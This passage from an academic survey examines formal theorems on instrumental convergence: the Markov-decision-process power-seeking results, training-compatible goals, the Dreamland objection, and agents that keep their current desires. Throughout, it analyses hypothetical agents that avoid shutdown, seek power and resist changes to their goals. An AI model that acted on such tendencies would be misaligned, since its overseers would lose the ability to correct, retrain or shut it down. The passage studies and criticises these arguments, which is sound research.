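Benson-Tilsen and Soares grant that their theorems are not mathematically difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's arguments obvious. Theorem 2 comes close to assuming its conclusion, because one of its conditions is that the resources enable the agent to do better. Its main use is to identify which assumptions someone would have to reject to expect an agent to leave a region alone.

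Tarsney answers Gallow more directly. The power Gallow had in mind depends on what the agent wants, but the size of an available set does not, so an observer can compare the sizes of two sets without knowing the agent's desires. Tarsney also denies that elementary results must be uninteresting. These results imply that agents may accept risks to reach a stronger position, and they cover survival, information and resources with a single argument.

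The answer works better for interiority (Proposition 2) than for inclusion (Proposition 1). A free birthday candle adds to an agent's available set if it lets the agent make some outcome more likely than the agent otherwise could. By Proposition 1, a random agent is then more likely than not to take the candle, which is very close to the result Gallow mocked. Proposition 2 doesn't apply to the candle, because an agent with no interest in that outcome gains nothing from it. Proposition 2 applies only to things that would improve the prospects of every agent with any preference at all, and general resources and survival are among the few plausible candidates.

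Even those usually require the agent to give something up. Tarsney concedes that most choices open some possibilities and close others, so real options will rarely, if ever, stand in either relation exactly. He compares the propositions to Good's theorem, which remains informative although information is almost never free. The comparison is fair, but Good's theorem is useful in practice mainly because one can calculate what a piece of information is worth to a particular agent and compare that with what the agent must give up to get it. The same calculation for capability requires knowing how much better the agent's favourite outcome is than the others, and an observer of a random agent doesn't know that.

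## Repeated choices without an end point: theorems on Markov decision processes

The decision trees discussed so far all end. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards, more often study agents that keep choosing indefinitely, and they have proved separate theorems about which early acts most goals favour.

### States, rewards and patience

The standard model of repeated choices without an end point is the *Markov decision process*. It has a finite set of states and a finite set of acts, and the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the act the agent picks. Each state s has a reward R(s), which the agent receives at every step it spends there. The agent maximises the expected sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 called the *discount rate*. Despite the name,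 a higher discount rate means a more patient agent. A reward ten steps ahead counts for about 90 per cent of its full amount when γ is 0.99, and about 0.1 per cent when γ is 0.5.

A *policy* is a plan that prescribes the same act whenever the agent is in the same state. There is always at least one optimal policy, even though there is no last choice for backward induction to start from.

In a Markov decision process, the rewards of the states determine the value of every history, whereas a desire function on a finite tree can assign any number to any outcome. With five states and ten steps, there can be nearly ten million histories, whose values are all determined by five rewards. Histories that pass through mostly the same states therefore have similar values. The agent can't want to visit a state exactly once, unless the states also record where it has been. Tarsney regards this restriction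 as the most important difference from his own framework, which uses finite trees.

Suppose an agent starts in a state with two available acts. One shuts it down permanently. The other takes it into a room, from which it must move to state x or state y and stay there permanently. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) describes each policy by its *visit distribution*, which is the discounted number of steps the agent spends in each state. When γ is 0.5, the visit distributions are as follows.

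| Policy | Start | Shutdown | Room | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Enter the room, then stay at x | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Enter the room, then stay at y | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Multiplying each entry in a policy's row by the reward of its state and adding the products gives the policy's value. The entries in every row sum to 1/(1 − γ), so policies differ only in how the agent's time is divided among states. The rows available from a state represent the agent's options there.

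### Power as average optimal value

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it by drawing a reward function at random and asking how well the agent could do from a given state if it acted optimally:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V*(s, γ) is the value of the best policy from state s, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over its current state. The factor in front turns a total over time into an average per step.

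Suppose the rewards of the five states are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent gets the same random reward at every step, so its power is 1/2. An agent in the room can pick the better of two random rewards, so its power is 2/3. Once it uses this choice by moving to x, its power falls to 1/2, because it can then only stay.

For a patient agent, only moves it can't undo make much difference to power. If two states lead to each other with certainty in a single step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their power differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ is 0.99.

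The formula assumes that the agent knows which acts lead to which states. In one sense anybody has the power to win a lottery, since some policy picks the winning ticket, but nobody knows which policy that is. Turner and colleagues therefore also define power relative to the policies an agent would actually find. Their example has five final states, two of which the agent can reach only through two particular acts among an astronomically large number. With rewards drawn as before, an agent that moves at random has power of 1/2, one that can find three of the final states has 3/4, and one that can find all five has 5/6. The agent gains power by learning, without any change in its surroundings, which fits Bostrom's claim that cognitive enhancement is a convergent means.

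Having more power after an act doesn't guarantee that the act is more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one act leads to a state with power of 3/4 and another to a state with power of 2/3, yet the first act is optimal only a third of the time for a very patient agent. These numbers arise if, for example, the first act leads to a waiting room, where the agent can stay permanently or move on to a second room with two permanent states, and the second act leads straight to the second room. The waiting room gives access to more final states, but the agent should go there only if it wants to stay, because the second act reaches the other two states sooner.

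### Copies of options and "most" rewards

To compare the options in two places, Turner and colleagues relabel states, much as Tarsney relabels outcomes. One set of visit distributions *contains a copy* of another if swapping the names of some pairs of states turns every distribution in the second set into one in the first. In their main example, an agent chooses between two rooms with two states each. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either state. In the left-hand room, it can stay in only one and must leave the other immediately. After relabelling, the agent can do everything on the right that it could do on the left, but not the reverse.

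They then say that a comparison holds for *most* rewards if, for every reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its numbers among the states make the comparison strictly true as make its strict opposite true. The same definition covers uncertainty about rewards, except that one rearranges a whole probability distribution. This is weaker than the usual meaning of "most", because an even split also satisfies it.

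If the rewards of all states are independent draws from the same distribution, rearranging them among the states doesn't change their joint distribution. A comparison that holds for most rewards then becomes an ordinary comparison of averages or probabilities.

Two of their theorems apply at every discount rate:

- If the visit distributions available from s contain a copy of those available from s′, then s has at least as much power as s′ for most rewards. The copy need not include options that are never uniquely best, such as alternating between two states when the agent could stay in either.
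- Suppose the visit distributions available after act a contain a copy of those available after act b, and the agent can reach the states beyond a and b only by taking one of those acts or an equivalent. Then for most rewards, a is at least as likely as b to be optimal.

The proofs pair each arrangement that makes the left-hand room better with one that makes the right-hand room better, by swapping the rewards of corresponding states. Different arrangements have different partners, so those that favour the left can't outnumber those that favour the right. In both theorems, "at least" becomes "more than" for some rewards if the larger set has an extra option that is sometimes uniquely best.

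### Why a patient agent tends to avoid shutdown

In the example with x and y, the agent shuts down if the reward of the shutdown state is greater than

(1 − γ) × R(room) + γ × max(R(x), R(y)).

If the rewards are again random numbers between 0 and 1, this quantity also lies between 0 and 1. A random number between 0 and 1 falls below a given number in that range with a probability equal to the number. So the agent avoids shutdown with a probability equal to the average of the expression above, which is

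(1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3 = 1/2 + γ/6.

| Discount rate | Chance of avoiding shutdown |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.2% |
| 0.5 | 58.3% |
| 0.9 | 65.0% |
| 0.99 | 66.5% |

A very impatient agent cares only about the next reward. The room and the shutdown state are equally likely to have the higher reward, so the probability that the agent stays on approaches 1/2. If the agent is very patient, it cares only about where it ends up. Each of the three possible places is equally likely to be its favourite, and two of them require it to stay on, so the probability approaches 2/3. Both limits hold for any continuous distribution, as long as the rewards are drawn from it independently.

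This is another example of the more-choices bias. When γ is 0.5, shutting down is the policy most likely to be best, at 41.7 per cent against 29.2 per cent for each of the other two, but the agent still usually enters the room because both of those policies begin that way.

Neither of the theorems that hold at every discount rate covers this choice. The agent reaches its final state one step sooner by shutting down than by entering the room, so no relabelling makes the visit distributions match. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, applies the theorem about optimal acts to shutdown at every discount rate, but the copy condition fails in his environment for the same reason. The mismatch can affect which act is favoured. For example, if γ is 0.1 and the five states have rewards of 2, 2, 2, 1 and 0 in some order, shutdown is better in nine of the 20 possible arrangements,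 the room is better in seven, and the agent is indifferent in four. If the agent also had to spend one step in an antechamber before shutting down, the condition would hold, and entering the room would be at least as good for most rewards at any discount rate.

For shutdown, Turner and colleagues instead use results about agents that don't discount and that maximise their long-run average reward. Only the states or cycles of states where such an agent ends up matter. Suppose one set of these possible endings contains a copy of another set, and the remaining endings share no states with either. For most rewards, the agent is then at least as likely to prefer an ending in the set that contains the copy as one in the other set. It follows that such an agent tends not to end up in any given permanent state if it could also reach another.

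The corollary applies to x and y as much as to shutdown. With a thousand permanent states and independent, identically distributed rewards, each state has a one in a thousand chance of being the agent's favourite. But an agent can pass through most states on its way somewhere else, as a robot might pause in the middle of a floor. It can't leave a shutdown state that leads only to itself, so it has to avoid shutdown if it would rather end up anywhere else. In Pac-Man, for example, the player can reach thousands of other endings by turning away from a ghost that would kill it at once. Most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive, although few of them resemble the game's usual score.

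In these theorems, an agent that is shut down keeps receiving the reward of that state at every step, so shutdown isn't bad in itself. The agent tends to avoid it because shutdown is only one of many possible endings.

Turner and colleagues warn that their results concern optimal policies, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal. They also warn that in many real tasks the agent can't observe the whole environment. Small irregularities in chance events can prevent one set of options from being an exact copy of another.

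### Decision-makers that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that agents act optimally. It considers any procedure that takes some setting, such as a utility function, and returns a choice. The procedure is *retargetable* n times over from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if every setting that makes it favour A has n rearrangements that make it favour B, and no two settings share any of these rearrangements. The main theorem states that if this holds, at least n times as many rearrangements of any setting make the procedure favour B as make it favour A.

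The simplest example has three outcomes: a ghost kills Pac-Man, he gets a cherry, or he gets an apple. If the utilities of these outcomes are 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six possible arrangements.

| How the procedure chooses | Arrangements that favour survival | Arrangements that favour death | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Picks the lowest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
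| Picks at random, giving higher utilities much better odds | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Turner and Tadepalli prove the same tendency for every procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. An agent that ignores utilities and picks one of the three outcomes at random also survives two-thirds of the time.

This generality makes the result harder to read as support for the convergence thesis, which concerns rational agents. An agent that tries to get what it likes least shows the same tendency as one that tries to get what it likes most, because both can bring about any of the three outcomes, two of which require survival.

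That ability matters because picking an outcome at random differs from moving at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random. Suppose that in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game they discuss in which the player explores a temple full of traps, only one of the five possible first moves saves the player's life. A procedure that we can retarget only between immediate moves will usually choose one of the four fatal moves, whereas a procedure that we can retarget between distant consequences will usually choose the safe one.

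Turner and Tadepalli argue that more capable training methods can be retargeted more easily. DQN, an early method, never learned to leave the temple's first room, so no change to the rewards could make it prefer a treasure elsewhere. Suppose a better method can explore three more rooms, and the agent is rewarded for each item it holds at the end. If the agent stays in the first room, the key there must carry a higher reward than the sword further on, so swapping the two rewards would send the agent after the sword. They call their analysis of this game semi-formal, and its extension to capable systems in the real world speculative. The argument does explain why a system's present weakness is poor evidence about its later behaviour, since if a system can't resist shutdown, its behaviour doesn't show whether its goals would favour resisting.

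### Goals that training leaves open

Engineers don't draw an agent's goals from every possible arrangement of rewards, so Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only the goals that fit the agent's training. Their *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour during training was optimal.

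They illustrate the idea with CoinRun, a game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level during training. The goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit that training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Suppose the trained agent enters a new situation in which it can shut down. Training did not constrain the rewards of states the agent never visited, so a goal that fits the training will still fit it if we swap the reward of shutdown with that of another new state. Krakovna and Kramar show that any goal that favoured shutdown no longer favours it after the swap, if the agent can keep returning to the other state and is patient enough. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

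The proof needs several assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal, and one can represent that goal by a reward function.
- Training picks the goal at random from those compatible with it.
- From the new situation, the agent can't get back to any state it visited in training.
- There are finitely many states and acts, no reward is negative, and the discount rate is high.

Krakovna and Kramar also treat shutdown differently from Turner and colleagues. The agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, but it can collect the reward of x or y at every later step. In the earlier example, with rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.9, this raises the chance of avoiding shutdown from 65 per cent to 99.9 per cent, although the theorem guarantees only a two-thirds chance.

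The requirement that no reward is negative is then crucial. If the rewards in the same example lie between −1 and 0 instead, further steps can't raise the agent's total reward, and it shuts down about 96 per cent of the time. In Turner and colleagues' model, subtracting 1 from every reward would make no difference, because an agent that has shut down still receives rewards. So the strength and even the direction of the shutdown result can depend on whether shutdown ends the rewards and whether the rewards for continuing are positive or negative on average.

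### What rearranged rewards can tell us about an agent

Thorstad objects that we can't infer how an actual agent will behave from facts about rearranged rewards. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Most rearrangements of these numbers would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has. Thorstad thinks the argument must be that this agent could easily have had one of the other arrangements, so we should expect many similar agents to avoid shutdown.

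Thorstad thinks this needn't be true of an agent that can learn values. He could help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values the two outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers gives the values of a robber, but it doesn't follow that he might easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do greatly increases the number of ways to assign the values so that they favour a crime, but hardly increases the chance that he will commit one. He also objects to the step from avoiding shutdown to disempowering humanity, and to letting so much depend on treating shutdown as a single state.

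Turner and colleagues concede part of this. They note that some arrangements may be more likely in practice than others, since designers usually try to specify good rewards, but add that this may be hard. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and suggests that an agent would very probably resist correction because most possible goals conflict with ours. That inference requires the agent's actual goal to be something like a random draw.

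One can defend counting arrangements as a way to represent ignorance, which is how Tarsney justifies his own condition about swapping utilities. If we have no reason to expect one arrangement rather than another, the share of arrangements that favour an act is also the probability that the act is favoured. Thorstad can reply that we aren't that ignorant about systems that people have designed and trained.

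Thorstad complains that Turner and colleagues' model leaves out training. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem answers this better, although they didn't write it as a reply to him. In their model, the other arrangements are goals that would have produced exactly the same behaviour throughout training. Good behaviour in training therefore doesn't by itself rule them out, and there is a clear sense in which the agent could have had one of them.

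But the answer still assumes that training selects among those goals at random, and CoinRun suggests that it doesn't. The agent there learned a simple goal, running to the end of the level, and applied it in new levels, rather than acquiring an arbitrary list of rewards for unfamiliar states. Similarly, Thorstad's upbringing presumably taught him something about harming people in general, which is why adding murder to the list of available crimes doesn't make him more dangerous.

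Suppose a patient agent can shut down or end up in any of n other permanent states. If all arrangements of rewards are equally likely, the odds are n to 1 against shutdown. If training makes each arrangement that favours shutdown k times as likely as each of the others, the odds become n to k, and the agent probably shuts down whenever k is greater than n. The theorems give n but place no limit on k, which can grow along with n when training teaches general lessons.

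## How the count of options depends on what is counted

The number n of other permanent states is partly the modeller's choice. The modeller can treat a robot in a corridor and the same robot a centimetre to the left as two states or one. If they are separate states, an agent may care a great deal about the difference or not at all. Any result that counts options therefore depends on how finely the modeller divides outcomes and on how closely the agent's desires for those outcomes are related.

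### When the later prizes are alike

In Take or Wait with three prizes, an agent whose desires for the prizes are unrelated waits two-thirds of the time. Suppose instead that the first prize is a bicycle and the later prizes are a red umbrella and a green one. An agent that likes one umbrella probably likes the other. Let the values of all three prizes have the same normal distribution, with correlation r between the two umbrellas and no correlation between either umbrella and the bicycle.

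The agent takes the bicycle if it is worth more than both umbrellas. Each of the bicycle's two leads has a variance of 2σ², and their covariance is (1 + r)σ², so the correlation between the leads is (1 + r)/2. By Sheppard's theorem,

P(the bicycle is best) = 1/4 + arcsin((1 + r)/2)/(2π).

| Correlation between the umbrellas | Chance of taking the bicycle | Chance of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
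| 0.5 | 38.5% | 61.5% |
| 0.8 | 42.8% | 57.2% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

When r is 1, the two umbrellas count as one prize, so the bias disappears, as in a game with two prizes. The bias can't reverse, because the agent takes the bicycle only if it prefers the bicycle to the red umbrella, which happens half the time.

Adding more umbrellas adds little bias. With nine umbrellas, each pair correlated at 0.8, the agent takes the bicycle about 31 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent if all ten prizes were unrelated. The nine umbrellas produce about as much bias as two unrelated later prizes would.

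How often the agent waits also depends on which prizes are alike. If every pair has the same correlation, below 1, each prize is equally likely to be the most desired, so the agent waits two thirds of the time. If the first prize has a correlation of 0.8 with one of the later two and the other is uncorrelated with both, the agent waits 71 per cent of the time.

The minimum probability that Gallow proved for acts in one-off decisions can also fail when options are similar. Suppose an agent can set a thermostat to 18, 20 or 22 degrees, and its desires rise or fall steadily with the temperature. It never likes 20 best, although the theorem gives each of three acts at least a 25 per cent chance of being best. The theorem does not apply here because its proof requires the values of different worlds to be independent. The agent is still equally likely to prefer either of any two acts.

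### Is independence a fair starting point?

One reader of Gallow's 2023 draft objected that worlds that share features should not have independent values. Another agreed and thought a Gaussian process that gives similar worlds similar values would be more realistic. Gallow kept the assumption that values are independent in *Instrumental Divergence*.

In the discussion of the draft, Gallow granted that his probability distribution over desires was the right thing to object to, but asked critics which distribution they would use instead. He said he had chosen the most natural one he could find, to be charitable to the convergence thesis and to read it in light of orthogonality. Any measure of similarity also depends on a judgment about which features matter, and an alien agent might not share that judgment.

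But we can be ignorant of an agent's desires without treating the values it gives different worlds as independent. Suppose ten yes-or-no features describe each world. The agent values a world by adding its weight for each feature that is present and subtracting its weight for each feature that is absent. We know nothing about the weights, so we treat them as independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. The values of two worlds that differ in only one feature then have a correlation of (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8, even though we don't know which features the agent likes.

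The values of the worlds become independent again if the agent also cares about patterns of features. In this version, the agent has a separate weight for each of the 1,024 possible sets of features, which applies to whether an even number of the features in that set are present. If all these weights come from the same normal distribution, the values of the 1,024 worlds are independent. Gallow's condition therefore treats "an even number of these seven features are present" as no less likely to matter to the agent than any single feature.

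Orthogonality allows an agent to value similar worlds in unrelated ways, but few real agents could have such desires. With 300 features, an agent would need more separate values than there are atoms in the observable universe, unless a compact rule generated them. An agent with limited memory is much more likely to value worlds by a manageable number of features, in which case worlds that share most of those features will have similar values. Assuming independence is a coherent way to represent having no information about desires, but it leaves out these correlations, which can change the results considerably.

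Dropping independence doesn't by itself meet the readers' objection either. Tarsney doesn't assume independence, but his symmetry condition lets any two outcomes swap values. Every pair of outcomes therefore has the same correlation, so the red umbrella is treated as no more like the green one than like the bicycle. Ignoring ties, each of three prizes is still the best a third of the time. Turner and colleagues' method of rearranging rewards among states also ignores which states are alike.

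### Counting one prize twice

Suppose the agent in the three-prize game can take the first prize with its left or right hand. If it values these as two unrelated outcomes, two of the four plans start with taking the first prize now, and the chance of waiting falls from 67 to 50 per cent. If the agent doesn't care which hand it uses, the chance stays at 67 per cent. If the values for the two hands have a correlation of 0.8, the chance is about 60 per cent.

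Recording a trivial detail can change the prediction, but only if the model also lets the agent care about that detail independently. If the agent's desires for near-duplicate outcomes were suitably correlated, dividing outcomes more finely would hardly change the prediction, because the near-duplicates would add almost nothing.

### Dreamland

Thorstad uses this dependence on the modeller's choices against Turner and colleagues' argument that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave. Inside, the agent can move between any two states in one step. Each state corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

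If Dreamland has enough states (three in Thorstad's example) and the agent can also stay in any of them, then Dreamland contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either of the two rooms it could enter instead. Turner and colleagues' own theorem then implies that entering Dreamland is at least as likely to be optimal as entering either room, for most rewards and at every discount rate.

Their measure of power gives a similar result. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, an agent in a Dreamland of nine states has power of 0.9, while one in a room with two permanent states has power of 2/3. The agent in Dreamland can only choose how to count sheep, but it scores higher because, in the model, it can care about the difference between two ways of counting as much as about anything else.

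How much this matters depends on how closely the rewards in Dreamland are related. Suppose a very patient agent chooses between Dreamland and a room with two permanent states. All rewards have the same normal distribution, and the rewards of the room's two states are unrelated to each other and to those in Dreamland. The agent then enters Dreamland with the following probabilities.

| States in Dreamland | Unrelated rewards | Correlation of 0.9 | Correlation of 0.99 |
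|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 10 | 83% | 48% | 38% |
| 100 | 98% | 57% | 41% |

Thorstad presents Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, the threat they describe is easy to remove, because engineers could teach agents about Dreamland. They could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states of Dreamland are much the same and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy with this reply, but says it abandons the counting argument. If an agent would treat a large network much as it treats a single shutdown state, we can infer little about whether it will avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

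A defender who accepts the first option can deny that anyone could build a large enough Dreamland. Suppose Dreamland offers a million ways of counting sheep. An agent outside might be able to count sheep in all the same ways while also rearranging the furniture. If a state records both the counting and the furniture, the outside world contains many copies of Dreamland, and the theorems favour staying out. This reply answers the engineering proposal, but it treats every combination of sheep and furniture as a separate option, which makes it even harder to see why the number of options should predict what an agent will do.

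The reply that similar states shouldn't count separately seems better, but similarity among the alternatives weakens the tendency to avoid shutdown without reversing it. If shutdown is a single state with nine unrelated alternatives, a very patient agent avoids it 90 per cent of the time. If the alternatives are correlated at 0.8 with one another but unrelated to shutdown, the figure falls to about 69 per cent, by the same calculation as for the nine umbrellas. If they are perfectly correlated, it falls to 50 per cent.

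To predict a strong tendency, the defender has to show that the alternatives to shutdown differ from one another much more than the states of Dreamland do, in ways agents are likely to care about. That is plausible if the alternatives include a forest, a factory and a city. But it assumes something about what agents are likely to want, and the theorems were attractive largely because they seemed to require no such assumption.

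### Positions that open different outcomes

Dreamland causes trouble because the theorem allows a sheep-counting state to swap places with a state in one of the rooms. Tarsney's results about inclusion and interiority don't involve swapping, since they compare two sets of lotteries over the same outcomes. The proofs don't use his symmetry condition, so the results still hold when similar outcomes have similar values. The agent on the line is still more likely than not to choose an upgrade that lets it do everything it could do before, and more.

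Few choices have that form, so Tarsney also compares available sets after relabelling outcomes. He allows this because an observer who doesn't know the agent's goals can't tell which outcomes matter to it.

Tarsney calls the resulting ranking of positions *permuted inclusion*. His Proposition 3 is that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower-ranked one. This follows from the symmetry condition, because the best lottery in a set is as likely to be better than the best in its relabelled copy as it is to be worse, and adding lotteries to the copy can't make its best one worse.

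The two choices can also be equally likely. In Tarsney's example, going up leads to one lottery and going down leads to a choice between two.

| Lottery | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first choice | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second choice | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

If outcomes 1 and 2 swap labels, the upper lottery becomes the first of the lower two, so going down leads to the higher position. But outcome 3 has the same probability in all three lotteries, so the agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it prefers outcome 2. The two preferences are equally likely. The second lower lottery is useful only to agents that would go down without it.

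Tarsney rules out such cases with *permuted interiority*, which requires W′, a relabelled copy of the weaker position's set W, to lie in the interior of the stronger position's set S. By Proposition 4, a random agent is then strictly more likely to choose the stronger position. The agent is as likely to prefer W to W′ as the reverse, and whenever it prefers W′, it also prefers S to W. If its desires rank W and W′ exactly equal, it still prefers S to both, because W′ lies in the interior of S. Changing those desires slightly can put W just ahead of W′ while leaving S ahead of W. Such desires have positive probability, so the agent is more likely to prefer S to W than the reverse.

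Some agents still choose the weaker position. Tarsney's own example of this doesn't quite fit his definition, because it uses mixtures of two outcomes out of four, which form a line with no interior. A case with three outcomes confirms the claim. The weaker position gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. From the stronger position, the agent can choose any of three lotteries, with probabilities of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), (0.5, 0.45, 0.05) and (0.5, 0.05, 0.45), or any mixture of them. Swapping outcomes 1 and 3 puts the weaker lottery inside the triangle formed by these three. An agent that wants only outcome 3 prefers the weaker position, which gives it an 80 per cent chance of that outcome instead of at most 45 per cent. If the values of the three outcomes are independent normal draws, about 60 per cent of agents choose the stronger position.

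Both permuted relations depend on the symmetry condition, so they share the weakness that Dreamland exposes. If an agent probably values two of the relabelled outcomes alike, a larger set of lotteries over those outcomes may not attract it.

### Why no ranking covers every case

These relations leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves in Proposition 5 that no complete ranking, such as one given by a numerical score, can predict a random agent's choices under every distribution of desires he allows.

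His proof compares two positions. In the first, the agent can remove any one outcome and face equal chances of the rest. In the second, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. With three outcomes, removing one leaves the other two with probability 1/2 each, while boosting one gives probabilities of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

| What pleases the agent | Expected utility of removing one outcome | Expected utility of boosting one outcome |
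|---|---|---|
| Two of the three outcomes, each worth 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| One of the three outcomes, worth 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The agent with two good outcomes removes the bad one and is certain to be satisfied. The agent with one good outcome can remove only one of the bad ones, so it prefers to boost the good one. Tarsney's conditions allow some distributions of desires in which almost every agent resembles the first, and others in which almost every agent resembles the second. A complete ranking must put one position at least as high as the other, so it fails for some of those distributions.

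More generally, suppose the three outcomes are worth 1, m and 0. Removing the worst outcome is worth (1 + m)/2 and boosting the best is worth 0.6 + 0.2m, so the agent prefers removal when m is greater than 1/3. The proportion of agents that prefer removal depends on how desires are distributed.

| How the three values arise | Agents that prefer removal |
|---|---|
| One good outcome and two equally bad | 0% |
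| Independent exponential draws: mostly poor outcomes, a few excellent | 50% |
| Independent uniform draws | 66.7% |
| Independent normal draws | 68% |
| Exponential draws reversed: mostly good outcomes, a few terrible | 80% |
| Two equally good outcomes and one bad | 100% |

Gallow's mirror symmetry would determine the direction here. It makes m at least 1/2 in at least half of all cases, so at least half of agents prefer removal. The ranking is incomplete because Tarsney requires it to hold for all the distributions he allows. With a single distribution, an observer could calculate which of any two positions a random agent is more likely to choose.

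Tarsney considers one natural score, which is the highest probability the agent can give a set of outcomes, averaged over every set. With three outcomes, the power to remove scores higher than the power to boost (0.6875 against 0.65), although an agent with only one good outcome always prefers to boost.

Tarsney argues that agents want different kinds of power. An agent that finds most outcomes nearly ideal wants to avoid the few bad ones, while one that finds most outcomes nearly worthless wants to make the few good ones more likely. If half the outcomes are good and half are bad, an agent mainly wants to end up in the better half and cares little about the very best or worst. An observer may therefore need to know something about the process that produced an agent's desires to predict which position it will choose. One reader of Gallow's draft reached a similar view by arguing that the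 only non-arbitrary distribution over goals is the one that training produces.

The incompleteness matters less when one position gives the agent *absolute power*, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that could pick any of the three outcomes would get 1 in both rows of the earlier table. That beats both removal and boosting for the agent with one good outcome, and ties with removal for the agent with two. Because expected utility changes continuously with the available lotteries, nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. But an agent surrounded by powerful rivals will more often face positions that none of the relations can rank.

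Tarsney concedes that absolute power may be impossible if outcomes are distinguished finely enough. An agent might be able to bring about any layout of a city but not control where every grain of sand in it lies. If the agent doesn't care about the sand, its power is absolute for its own purposes, but an observer can't know this without knowing something about its desires.

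## Early acts that change the agent's own desires

Nearly every result so far assumes the agent will make its later choices with the desires it has now, but some acts change those desires. Suppose a chess player could take a pill that replaces her love of chess with a love of tennis. If somebody else has already planned all her weekends, the pill won't affect how she spends them, and she has no reason to refuse it unless she cares which game she loves. If she will plan them herself, the pill will lead her to spend them playing tennis, which is a waste by her present desires.

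In a one-off decision, new desires have no later choice to affect, so changing one's desires is an act like any other. By Proposition 3, a random desire function is as likely to favour changing them as keeping them.

### Keeping or changing

Gallow considers a two-stage decision. At the first stage, the agent either keeps its desires or adopts new ones that would make it prefer prize a to prize b. At the second, it picks a prize based on the desires it then has. The agent is a sophisticated chooser, so at the first stage it takes its later choice as given.

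Suppose first that it cares only about which prize it gets.

| Present ranking | Prize if it keeps its desires | Prize if it changes them | Better first act |
|---|---|---|---|
| a above b | a | a | Neither |
| b above a | b | a | Keep |

The two rankings are equally likely when desires are sampled randomly, so half of all desire functions strictly favour keeping the agent's current desires, the other half are indifferent, and none favours changing them. An agent that tosses a coin when it is indifferent keeps its desires 75 per cent of the time.

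In a grand-world decision, the agent may also care about the change itself, so the same prize can have a different value depending on whether the agent kept its desires. The agent can expect to reach one of three worlds, in which it keeps its desires and gets a, keeps them and gets b, or changes them and gets a. It changes its desires only if the third world is worth more to it than either of the others, much as an agent in Take or Wait compares the first prize with the best of the rest. If the three values are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the largest, so the agent changes its desires with probability 1/3 and keeps them with probability 2/3.

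Gallow reaches a weaker conclusion by a different argument. If the agent would choose a after keeping its desires, that is evidence that it highly values keeping them and getting a. Of the six rankings of the three worlds, three put "keep and get a" above "keep and get b", and two of those three also put "keep and get a" above "change and get a". The same is true if it would choose b. Gallow says only that the agent is more than 50 per cent likely to keep its desires, because his conditions allow the values to have different spreads. His bounds for three acts put the chance between 50 and 75 per cent. It is close to 75 when the value of changing varies little, and it can be exactly 50 when that value is always either far above or far below the other two.

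This bias arises because the agent cannot control what it will pick once its desires have changed. It does not come from having more choices later, since the agent picks between two prizes either way. If the agent could bind its later self to take b, it could reach a fourth world, "change and get b". There would then be two worlds in which it keeps its desires and two in which it changes them. If the values of these four worlds were independent and similarly distributed, the agent would be equally likely to keep its desires or change them.

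Independence is again a strong assumption, because two of the three worlds contain the same prize. Suppose instead that a world's value is the value of the prize plus the value the agent places on having kept or changed its desires. All these components are independent normal draws. Let τ be the spread of the agent's attitudes to keeping and changing, divided by the spread of the prizes' values. The agent changes its desires if it likes changing more than keeping, and by more than the amount, if any, by which it prefers b to a. This gives

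P(keep) = 3/4 − arctan(τ)/(2π).

| Spread of attitudes to the change, relative to the prizes (τ) | Chance of keeping desires |
|---|---|
| 0, with a coin toss for ties | 75% |
| 0.5 | 67.6% |
| 1 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 57.4% |
| 10 | 51.6% |

The more an agent's desires concern the prizes, the more likely it is to protect those desires. If it cares mostly about the change in its desires itself, the odds that it protects them are nearly even, because a random agent is as likely to welcome the change as to dislike it.

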